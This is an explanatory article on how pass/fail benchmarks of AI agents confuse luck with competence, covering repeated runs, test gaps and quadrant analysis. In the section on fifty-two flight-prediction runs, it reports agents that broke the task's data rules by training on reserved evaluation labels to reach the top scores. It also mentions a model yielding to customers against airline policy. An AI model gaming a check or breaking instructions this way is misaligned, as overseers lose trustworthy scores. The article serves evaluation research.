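# Luck and competence in AI agent evaluation: what pass/fail results miss and how quadrant analyses combine outcome and process scores

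## What do outcome, process, luck and competence mean when an AI agent is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and operate office programs, and rely heavily on test results to decide which ones to trust. Most of these tests grade only the end state, as a pass or a fail, so an agent that could do such tasks repeatedly can get the same grade as one that got lucky. Work on distinguishing the two draws on software testing, the study of abilities in cognitive science, and older research into how people judge one another's decisions.

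### One run, from task to grade

For example, each task in SWE-bench, a widely used family of software-repair tests, starts from a real bug report or change request (an "issue") in a public code project and a copy of the project from before anyone dealt with the issue. The agent does not see the developers' fix or the automated tests they submitted with it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe to Generate* that benchmark builders generally adopt those tests unchanged, without checking how much of the required behaviour they cover.

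One example task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue asks that Django, when it starts the command-line program of the PostgreSQL database, pass the user's password through an environment variable, a named text value that one program passes to another. In a run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task, the model might start by reading the issue and asking to search the project for the relevant file. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions, carries out the search and returns the result. The model then reads the file, requests an edit, perhaps runs some tests, and declares the work finished. This leaves a patch, a set of changed lines. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. Under the rule that *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) sets out, the task counts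 as resolved only if the patch passes the tests that reveal the issue and breaks none of the older ones.

That verdict is an outcome score, which grades only the end state. The end state can differ from what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, uses the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so the same model may get a different result in a different scaffold.

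The run also leaves a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results in order. A process score, based on this record, rates how the agent worked. The score can come from fixed rules, a human reader or a judge, which is a language model that grades a trajectory or an answer. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that resolve the same issue. One looks in a few well-chosen places, finds the root cause, makes a small fix and verifies it. The other keeps trying similar edits, loops through failed checks and eventually finds a patch that works. SWE-bench marks both as resolved.

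Both scores depend on the task, and they can vary between runs because an agent may act differently each time, even under the same conditions. Each pairing of agent and task therefore has a success probability, which is the chance that a repeated run passes. Anthropic gives the example of a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. Evaluators summarise repeated runs with figures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.

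### Competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who does well by cheating, without competence, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a system has a capacity.

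A definition of competence suited to testing has to specify what the capacity is for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Since "reliably" has to be judged over some range, competence can be defined as a stable disposition to succeed, by means that would work, across a stated range of tasks and conditions. A claim of competence therefore covers both recorded runs and runs that nobody has carried out. Success probability is narrower because it concerns one task under one set of conditions.

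A tester can't judge competence without stating the range of situations it should cover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of Maha, who finds her way by a fixed rule about right turns. The rule works while the streets are open, but fails if one of the turns is blocked or she is in another city. The paper also discusses BERT, an early language model that tended to judge that a conclusion followed from a premise if all the conclusion's words appeared in the premise. This shortcut scores well on some test sets. Whether it counts as competence depends on whether the tester is asking about sentences like the ones in those test sets or about understanding language generally.

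### Three ways to pass by luck

A pass is lucky when it is due more to chance, a gap in the check or favourable conditions than to competence, and these causes work in different ways.

An agent's result depends partly on chance because a language model picks each piece of text from a set of likely continuations, and a small early difference can lead to a different approach. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks, and found that runs of the same agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then develop into different strategies. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, so the better run alone would have given too favorable an impression of the model.

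The check has a gap when the tests leave something out, as in the Django password task. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only a password that is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that omit the conversion and pass the test, but fail when the password is a number. The seriousness of that fault is debatable, since the issue as they summarise it does not mention numeric passwords. A second Django case, from Li and colleagues, is less debatable. The issue changes the output of a function called `escape()`, which another function, `urlize()`, reads. One agent's patch updated `escape()` but not `urlize()`, which still relied on the old format. The patch passed because no test exercised `urlize()`.

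Such gaps are common enough to change scores. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, where the original tests accepted a patch that left five instances of the fault in place. It also reports the reverse error, in which tests rejected three valid Opus patches for not storing a value the way the reference fix did.

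An agent can also pass because the test conditions happen to suit a narrow method. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes models that start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need no packages. Across the whole benchmark, the same model with the same scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since calibrated the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0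 so that the limits should not affect the results.

The package-installing agent counts as lucky only if the range of machines considered includes small ones. If all its users have large machines, it is competent for their purposes.

Repeating a run exposes success that depended on a fortunate choice, because the agent will soon make a different one. It doesn't expose success that depended on an untested function or an ample memory allowance, because those are present in every run. Success is fragile if it would often disappear when the run was repeated or the conditions changed, and robust if it would mostly survive both. Sahoo and colleagues use "Lucky Pass" more specifically, for passing runs with visible symptoms of poor work, such as blind retries or missing verification. Those symptoms may indicate luck, but an agent that nearly always succeeds can still produce a clumsy run, and a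 tidy run can end in a faulty patch that a weak test misses.

### Outcome bias and the decision matrix

People have complained about judging decisions by results since at least the seventeenth century. The standard experimental evidence that people do this comes from Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. This may understate the effect, because each student saw both versions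 and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

The students may have thought the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey also tested monetary gambles. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined the results and that the decision-maker had no further information. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the gamble paid off and −6.5 when it did not. In another experiment, participants predicted a physician's future competence, which is closer to what a tester of agents wants to know. The physician had only made the decision, and others had operated. Good outcomes still raised the predictions by an average of 3.41 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect in the same direction.

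In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias, though the group is too small to give more than a rough estimate. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. In 1988, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes should not count, yet showed the bias anyway. The later sample suggests that many people who show the bias are not breaking their own rule, because they believe outcomes should count.

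Judging a decision by its outcome is not always wrong. Baron and Hershey grant that an outcome is fair evidence when the person judging does not know what the decision-maker knew. They also grant that people can learn about unknown odds from repeated outcomes, as they can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards. It is an error to give the outcome weight when the person judging already knows the facts behind the decision.

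Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, two decision researchers, put the distinction into a two-by-two matrix in their book *Winning Decisions*, which Mauboussin, in *More Than You Know*, reproduces for investors:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Deserved success | Bad break |
| **Bad process** | Dumb luck | Poetic justice |

Mauboussin's example of dumb luck is a blackjack player who asks for another card while holding seventeen and gets a four, making twenty-one. Kelman's example, in *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022), is a drunk driver who gets home safely.

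*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column by the statistician Mark Otto, restates the matrix with the labels deserved win, bad beat, dumb luck and just deserts. Otto uses the poker term "resulting" for judging a decision by how it turned out, and argues that dumb luck does the most damage because it gets rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. He offers no data for this, but agent development can reward dumb luck fairly literally. Sahoo and colleagues point out that builders of training datasets commonly select trajectories by whether they passed, so a model may learn as readily from a blundering success as from a sound one. A quadrant analysis of agents applies the same matrix, sorting runs by whether their outcome and process scores are high or low.

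### Where agents differ from human decision-makers

An evaluator of an AI agent has two advantages over someone judging the bypass decision. The operation can't be repeated, but the evaluator can restore the project to its starting state and run the agent ten more times to estimate its probability of success. The evaluator also has the trajectory, a log of the run. Baron and Hershey's best excuse for relying on outcomes was not knowing what the decision-maker knew and considered, and a log supplies much of that information. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that a successful bug fix might reflect understanding or might be a patch copied from the project's version history. The test result is the same either way, but the log can show which happened. They also warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the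 agent saw, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of its instructions.

In other respects the agent is harder to judge. Chance affects the agent's decisions throughout a run, whereas the physician makes one decision and chance acts afterwards. Evaluators also have to rely on an imperfect test to establish whether the agent succeeded, which isn't necessary to know whether a patient survived the operation. And software repair has no standard for judging process like the known odds of the gambles, which let anyone work out whether a choice was good. Anthropic advises evaluators that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee.

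## Why can a passed task not show whether the agent was competent or lucky?

A lucky pass and a competent pass get the same outcome score. All 1,136 passing runs that Sahoo and colleagues assessed count as passes, for example, though their process score puts 10.7% of them in its lowest group. This does not yet make outcome data useless, because testers have many tasks and can repeat runs. The full argument needs three premises:

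1. One pass is weak evidence about the agent's success probability on that task.
2. When an agent attempts each task once, its results depend on its average success probability, and not on how that probability varies from task to task.
3. Repeating runs under the same conditions measures how often the agent satisfies the check, which may differ from how often it does the job properly.

### A single pass

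Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's success probability on a task is 0.9 or 0.3. A pass is three times as likely at 0.9 as at 0.3, so the tester should multiply the odds in favour of 0.9 by three. A tester who started with even odds should now be 75% confident in 0.9, while one who started at 10% should go up to 25% and still think the agent is probably the weak one. A failure would have been stronger evidence, since it favours 0.3 by 7 to 1.

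With independent runs these ratios multiply, so three passes in a row favour a success probability of 0.9 over 0.3 by 27 to 1. Closer probabilities take many more runs to tell apart. Five straight passes favour 0.9 over 0.8 by only about 1.8 to 1. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the usual estimate of statistical error is zero when every run passes, but that this does not mean the true success probability is 1. An agent with a success probability of 0.86 would pass 20 out of 20 runs about 5% of the time.

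The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, so it makes sense to speak of its probability of passing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives an example in which the task was to let programmers loop directly over a Django class called Paginator. Two runs of a Qwen model, on the setting that should make its output most repeatable, produced identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens (fragments of words). One then went on to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. A tester who had only the second run would have recorded a success, with no sign that the agent could easily have failed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "luck recorded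 as competence" for a pass that holds one time in five.

An agent with no relevant ability would almost never fix a Django bug, so an agent that succeeds with probability 0.3 has some ability but also needs some luck.

### A benchmark run once

Most benchmarks contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, and one might hope that the luck averages out. It does, but only for the average.

Milletarì and Kundu model a benchmark as a random draw of tasks from a larger population, in which each task has its own fixed success probability for the agent. In their example, the agent has a 0.2 chance of passing one kind of task, which makes up three quarters of the draws, and a 0.8 chance of passing the other kind. Its chance of passing a randomly drawn task is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If each task is attempted only once, a second agent with a 0.35 chance on every task is just as likely to produce any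 given sequence of passes and failures. Testing both agents on a thousand more tasks, once each, would give a more precise estimate of the 35% but would not show whether the chance of success varies between tasks.

Let p be the success probability on a task and μ its average over tasks. The variance of a single result is the sum of the variation between tasks, Var(p), and the average variation between runs of the same task, E[p(1 − p)]. This sum always equals μ(1 − μ). For a given μ, an agent with more variation between tasks has that much less between runs, and the tester can observe only the total, which stays the same.

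This matters because agents with the same average can be very different to work with. Suppose there are 50 tasks. Agent A always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 20. Agent B has a 0.6 chance on each. The figures follow by arithmetic:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five runs passes) | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 (all five runs pass) | 60% | 7.8% |
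| Chance that a task passed once passes again | 100% | 60% |

The 7.8% is 0.6 to the fifth power. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that this shortcut requires independent runs with the same success probability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "success" for the chance that one run of a task succeeds and "reliability" for the chance that all of them do. A and B have equal success but very different reliability. A business with a steady supply of the 30 tasks should prefer A, while B would suit a business that can easily check results and retry.

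The last row of the table is the most relevant to luck because it measures how fragile the passes are. In general, the chance that a passed task passes again is the average of p² divided by the average of p. For a 60% score, that chance can be anything from 60% to 100%, and one run per task cannot show where an agent falls in that range. Real agents tend to fall between A and B. For example, when Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks, it passed 24 at least once and 12 of those every time.

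On a fixed list of 50 tasks, A scores exactly 30 every time, whereas B's score typically varies by three or four tasks. A score of 37 would identify the agent as B only if the tester already knew it was either A or B. Testers do not know in advance how many tasks an agent has mastered, so the score could also come from an agent that always solves those particular 37. Singh and Singh (2026) acknowledge in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, on a fixed, labelled benchmark, the exact pass frequency on each task would in principle determine its success probability. Getting that frequency takes many runs of the task, though, and one run supplies only a 0 or a 1.

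### Several runs per task

A second run of the benchmark quickly distinguishes A from B, because A gets the same result on every task while B gets a different result on about 24 of the 50.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes the same effect with coins. If a large number of coins are flipped twice each, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up about a quarter of the time, then almost all the coins must be close to fair. Heads and tails balance overall, and if many coins were biased in either direction, there would be more matching pairs. Two flips per coin can therefore be enough to describe the whole collection, even though they are too few to judge any one coin.

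With n runs per task, a tester can work out the share of tasks with no passes, one pass, and so on up to n. If p is the agent's chance of passing a given task on each run, those shares determine only the averages across tasks of p, p² and every further power up to pⁿ, which statisticians call the first n moments of the distribution of p. This is because the chance of c passes in n runs is a constant times p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c). Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than n, so the averages of higher powers cannot affect the shares.

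The k-th moment is the average of p^k, which is the same as pass^k. With five runs per task, a tester can estimate pass^1 to pass^5 directly, but pass^6 only with extra assumptions. Tian and colleagues estimate the moments with the standard estimator for pass^k. For each task, it divides the number of ways to pick k passing runs by the number of ways to pick any k runs. An agent that passed four runs out of five gets 6/10 = 0.6 for pass^2 on that task. Squaring the pass rate gives 0.64, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

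Two runs per task are not always enough to tell agents apart. Suppose agent C has a success probability of 0.3 on half of all tasks and 0.7 on the other half, while agent D has 0.9 on a fifth of tasks and 0.4 on the rest. Both should pass twice on 29% of tasks, once on 42% and never on 29%, so two runs per task cannot distinguish them, however many tasks there are. Yet D's pass^10 is about 7.0% and C's is 1.4%. Singh and Singh prove that such pairs exist for every number of runs per task. More tasks make the observed shares more precise, but only more runs per task give information about higher moments of the distribution of success probabilities, so neither can replace the other.

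The gap can be very large for long extrapolations. Singh and Singh took a public dataset with 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama 3 models on mathematics and programming, and asked what a tester could infer from 16 attempts per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. In the four cases they examined, the highest failure rate after 1,000 attempts consistent with such data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Some results, including those of A and B, fit only one distribution. If the agent always passes a task in both runs or neither, every success probability must be 0 or 1, and if the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, every task must have the same success probability.

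The same problem arises in testing people. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to know how ability was distributed among people who had each answered only a few test questions. Later mathematical results are fairly encouraging. Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to shift to match the true ones. Using each item's observed pass rate as the estimate gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of trials per item. With enough items, their method gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), but for five runs that is only 0.05.

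A tester who repeats runs can learn a good deal about chance, but can't use the distribution to tell which individual passes were lucky. If agent C attempts every task once, 30% of its passes will come from tasks it has only a 0.3 chance of passing. Even a tester who knew C's distribution perfectly would have to run the tasks again to find out which passes those are.

### When the check or the conditions are at fault

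Repeating a task doesn't help if the test fails to check for the error. In the Django password task, one agent leaves out the conversion to text in every run, and another always includes it. The original test tries only a text password, so it accepts both patches every time. Both agents have a pass^k of 100% for any k, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1 after any number of runs.

Partial gaps in a check cause the same problem less obviously. Let s be the chance that the agent produces a sound solution, and let b be the chance that the check accepts an unsound one. If the check accepts all sound solutions, the pass rate is s + (1 − s) × b. An agent with s = 0.9 passes 90% of the time with a perfect check, and so does an agent with s = 0.5 with a check that accepts 80% of unsound solutions. Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of the pass rate, but the tester has to inspect the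 solutions or write a better check to find out what share of the passes came from sound solutions.

An agent's probability of success therefore always depends on the test set-up. Singh and Singh call it "operational", because changing the time limit, the scorer or the software that extracts the answer changes the quantity being measured. Regrading the same output does not help either, because a grading program that is consistent, as it should be, also repeats its mistakes. Sediqin and colleagues ran each task's grading program five times on the same saved output, and the five verdicts agreed on each of the 108 tasks they studied.

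Favourable conditions have the same effect. The package-installing agent will pass repeatedly on a machine with plenty of memory, and an agent that copies the fix from the project's version history can keep passing while that history is available. The choice of tasks is also a condition, and Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly treats consistent results under identical conditions as only one part of reliability.

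### How far the argument reaches

Outcomes can be evidence of competence, but a pass on a single run is weak evidence. Running a benchmark once does not show how much the agent's probability of success varies across tasks. Even many repeated runs cannot separate competence from luck if the check or the test conditions are at fault.

This limit does not apply to every outcome test. A tester could try the password patch with a numeric password, or move the package-installing agent to a small machine. Both tests look only at the end state, but they would show whether success depended on the gap or the memory. The stronger tests that Yu and colleagues ran on patches from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were also outcome tests. In principle, a tester could measure competence without opening a trajectory by sampling the whole stated range of tasks and conditions, with a sound check and enough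 repetitions, because a method that does not work should fail somewhere in that range.

But the tester has to think of the numeric password first. A trajectory can suggest what to try, for example by showing that the agent never checked what type of value the password might be. Process evidence is therefore useful, but not logically necessary.

### Objections

Many users would say they do not care how an agent works as long as it gets the job done. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025) build on this view in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the AI company Writer. They are right when the job is finished and the user can check the result. For example, a traveller whose reservation is correct has no reason to read the agent's log.

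Kirgis and colleagues answer what they call the "a win is a win" principle by pointing out that people mostly use test results to predict future runs. They give an example from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a second model plays the customer. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly the same pass^5 on its airline tasks. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the customer pressed for something the airline's policy forbids, which would matter even to an airline that cares only about results.

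Users also cannot always see the result that matters to them. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes data analyses that finish without an error message and look plausible, but rest on flawed assumptions. Even AlShikh and colleagues measure more than end states. Their eleven measures include how often a human had to step in and how well the agent chose its tools, and both require a record of the run. Their data are simulated, so the study cannot show whether outcomes alone would have been enough.

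All this is largely an argument for better checks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the agent passes only if the final database contains exactly the required changes and no incorrect extra ones. Where the designer can specify the correct end state completely, a check like this removes most of the gap between passing a task and doing it correctly. This is much harder for software, which has to work on inputs that nobody has listed. Strict checks can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions and reference answers that contradicted the policy. Leaving those tasks out raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the faults there had mostly made competent work fail. Even with a perfect check, a single pass is only three times as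 likely from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time as from one that succeeds 30% of the time. Repeated runs distinguish the two better, and Thinkingbox's designers ran every task 20 times.

If luck means chance, an agent that passes nearly every task can't just be lucky. An agent with a 0.3 chance on each of 50 tasks would pass 45 of them less than once in a trillion attempts. A high average success probability also limits how much that probability can vary between tasks. If the average is 95%, at most 10% of tasks can have a success probability of 0.5 or less, whereas with an average of 60% the limit is 80%. So premise 2, that one run per task doesn't show how success probability varies between tasks, is much weaker when the agent passes nearly everything.

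A high score can still be due to something that helps the agent on many tasks at once, such as a generous memory allowance or test writers' habit of trying only the simplest input. Chance averages out over many tasks because it affects each task separately, but adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce the effect of a shared advantage.

Finally, a tester could replace pass or fail with a continuous grade, such as the share of requirements met. This gives more information, since solutions graded 0.95 and 0.55 might both count as passes. A grade can also cover qualities that the tests ignore. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

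Grades do not solve the problem of relying on a single run. One agent might always earn 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, while another earns 0.9 or 0.5 at random on every task. If each is run once on randomly drawn tasks, they produce the same mixture of grades, just as A and B produce the same mixture of passes and failures. Partial credit is also not especially stable in practice. When Sediqin and colleagues sorted graded results into pass, partial and fail, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, changed group over five runs. A finer scale also does not fix gaps in the check, since a function that no test exercises does not affect the grade.

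## Can more outcome data separate luck from competence?

A tester who doubts an agent's passes can investigate them before reading any trajectories. Rerunning each task shows which passes depended on chance, and changing the task's wording or the tools' behaviour shows which depended on the original conditions. In unpredictable settings such as stock trading, the tester can calculate how well random choices would have done. These methods use only outcomes and detect a good deal of luck, but all of them can miss a fault in the pass/fail check.

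### Repeating the run

Testers usually summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k, the chance that all k pass. Pass@k comes from early work on code-writing models, and pass^k comes from τ-bench. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and passes three times. Five runs make ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Only one pair contains two failures, so the other nine contain at least one pass and pass@2 is 0.9.

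| Passes in five runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 60.0% | 76.7% | 43.3% |

In general, if c of m runs passed, the estimate of pass@k for that task is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark figure is the average over tasks. If the agent got the same result on every run of a task, for every task, pass@2 and pass^2 would be equal. Here they differ by 33 points, entirely because of the two tasks on which the agent's results varied.

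*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* applied this method on a large scale, collecting 60,000 trajectories. The study tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds each, at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model further trained in software repair, averaged 31.4% in one scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who got the lowest score first and the highest second could report a gain of 3.6 points without having changed anything.

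The range compares only the highest and lowest scores, so it overstates the usual error. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, so two runs of the same agent typically differ by a point or two. That difference is still large enough to account for many of the improvements that developers announce based on one run each.

Results on individual tasks vary much more than the benchmark average, as the figures for two of the combinations show:

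| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, in the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. If it always solved the same tasks, both would be 34.4%. The agent falls between these extremes, solving some tasks consistently and many others only sometimes. Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that a pass would be followed by four more. This is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2, so more than half of DeepSWE-preview's passes were fragile by this fairly strict standard.

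The scaffold strongly affected results, with Devstral-2 scoring 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. The largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, also came from Devstral-2, in the scaffold where it scored lower. How much chance affects an agent's results therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

A headline figure can hide whether a model completes the same tasks every time or succeeds on each task only some of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. On tasks of that length, pass^5, the share of tasks completed in all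 five of five attempts, would be 50% if the model always completed the same half of the tasks, but only 3% if it had a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

### Turning the randomness off

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The servers that run the model process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most likely. In all six comparisons in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the standard deviation between runs was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. Two runs did diverge later at temperature 0, at the 56th token instead of the 5th for DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, but trajectories run to many thousands of tokens, which left plenty of room for them to differ. Temperature 0 also lowered that agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

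A deterministic agent can still pass every repeated run by luck. If it happens to search the right directory first, it will do so in every run, and the tester will see five passes out of five. If a user phrases the request slightly differently, the agent may search the wrong directory first every time, and the tester's repeated runs would not reveal this.

The only way to average out chance is therefore to run the agent more often. The number of runs each agent needs is roughly

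n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the true difference that the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. As each run covers 500 tasks, comparing two agents that are a point apart would take 36,000 trajectories. A 5-point improvement takes only two runs each, so large gains are cheap to confirm.

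### Fifty-two attempts at one job

A company that wants an agent for one job may care less about averages over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, therefore studied a single task in depth. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and may run 40 experiments to improve it. The outcome score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148. The study paired each of three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, instructions and computing budget, for 312 runs in all.

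The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker scaffold had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate that telling the scaffolds apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Even switching to a larger model, which clearly raised the average (by 0.0091), would appear to lower the score 28% of the time to someone who ran each model once.

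This does not mean that success on the task was mostly luck, because every run that followed the task's rules beat the starting program, the worst by only 0.0007. One or two runs would have been a fair indication that these agents can improve the program, and fifty-two are plenty to show it, but they are barely enough to show which agent is best at it. A team that only wants a good program can make three attempts and keep the best valid one, which raised the median score by 0.0081.

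Ten of the 312 runs were invalid because they broke the data rules. Five trained on a labelled file that the instructions reserved for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. Some of the extra performance may have been real, since the evaluation file supplied more recent data, but the agents used prohibited methods to get it.

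Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each finished program used its data and reading every suspicious case. They also tried a screen based on scores alone, which flagged runs that did much better on the evaluation file than on the hidden flights. It would have thrown out two valid runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. More runs would not have helped a tester who picks the top score, because a larger sample contains more rule-breakers that could have that score.

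The repeated runs also did not reveal a weakness that valid programs shared. The hidden flights came from 2006, the same year as the evaluation file that the agents had used to choose between versions. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the finished programs and applied them to a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 valid programs did worse than the starting program. Within a pairing, the runs' rankings in 2006 and 2007 were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers did not establish why the gain shrank, but more repetitions on 2006 flights could not have revealed the drop.

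### Changing the conditions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes a more general method. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had dropped 24 other airline tasks with known errors. Each agent first ran every task five times under the same conditions.

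The study calculates outcome consistency from these runs. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that passed, and the overall figure is the average over tasks. Five passes or five failures give 1, a 4–1 split gives 0.36 and a 3–2 split gives 0.04.

The consistency score is biased upward when there are few runs. An agent that passes or fails each run on the toss of a fair coin ought to score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes all five have the same result. Of the 32 equally likely sequences, 2 are unanimous, 10 split 4–1 and 20 split 3–2, so the average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32 = 0.2. With K runs the average is 1/K, or 0.5 for two runs. For five runs, replacing a score C with (5C − 1)/4 removes this bias on average, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 0.5. The bias doesn't change the ranking of models that all had five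 runs, but it makes each one look more consistent than it was, and it would distort comparisons with a study that used ten.

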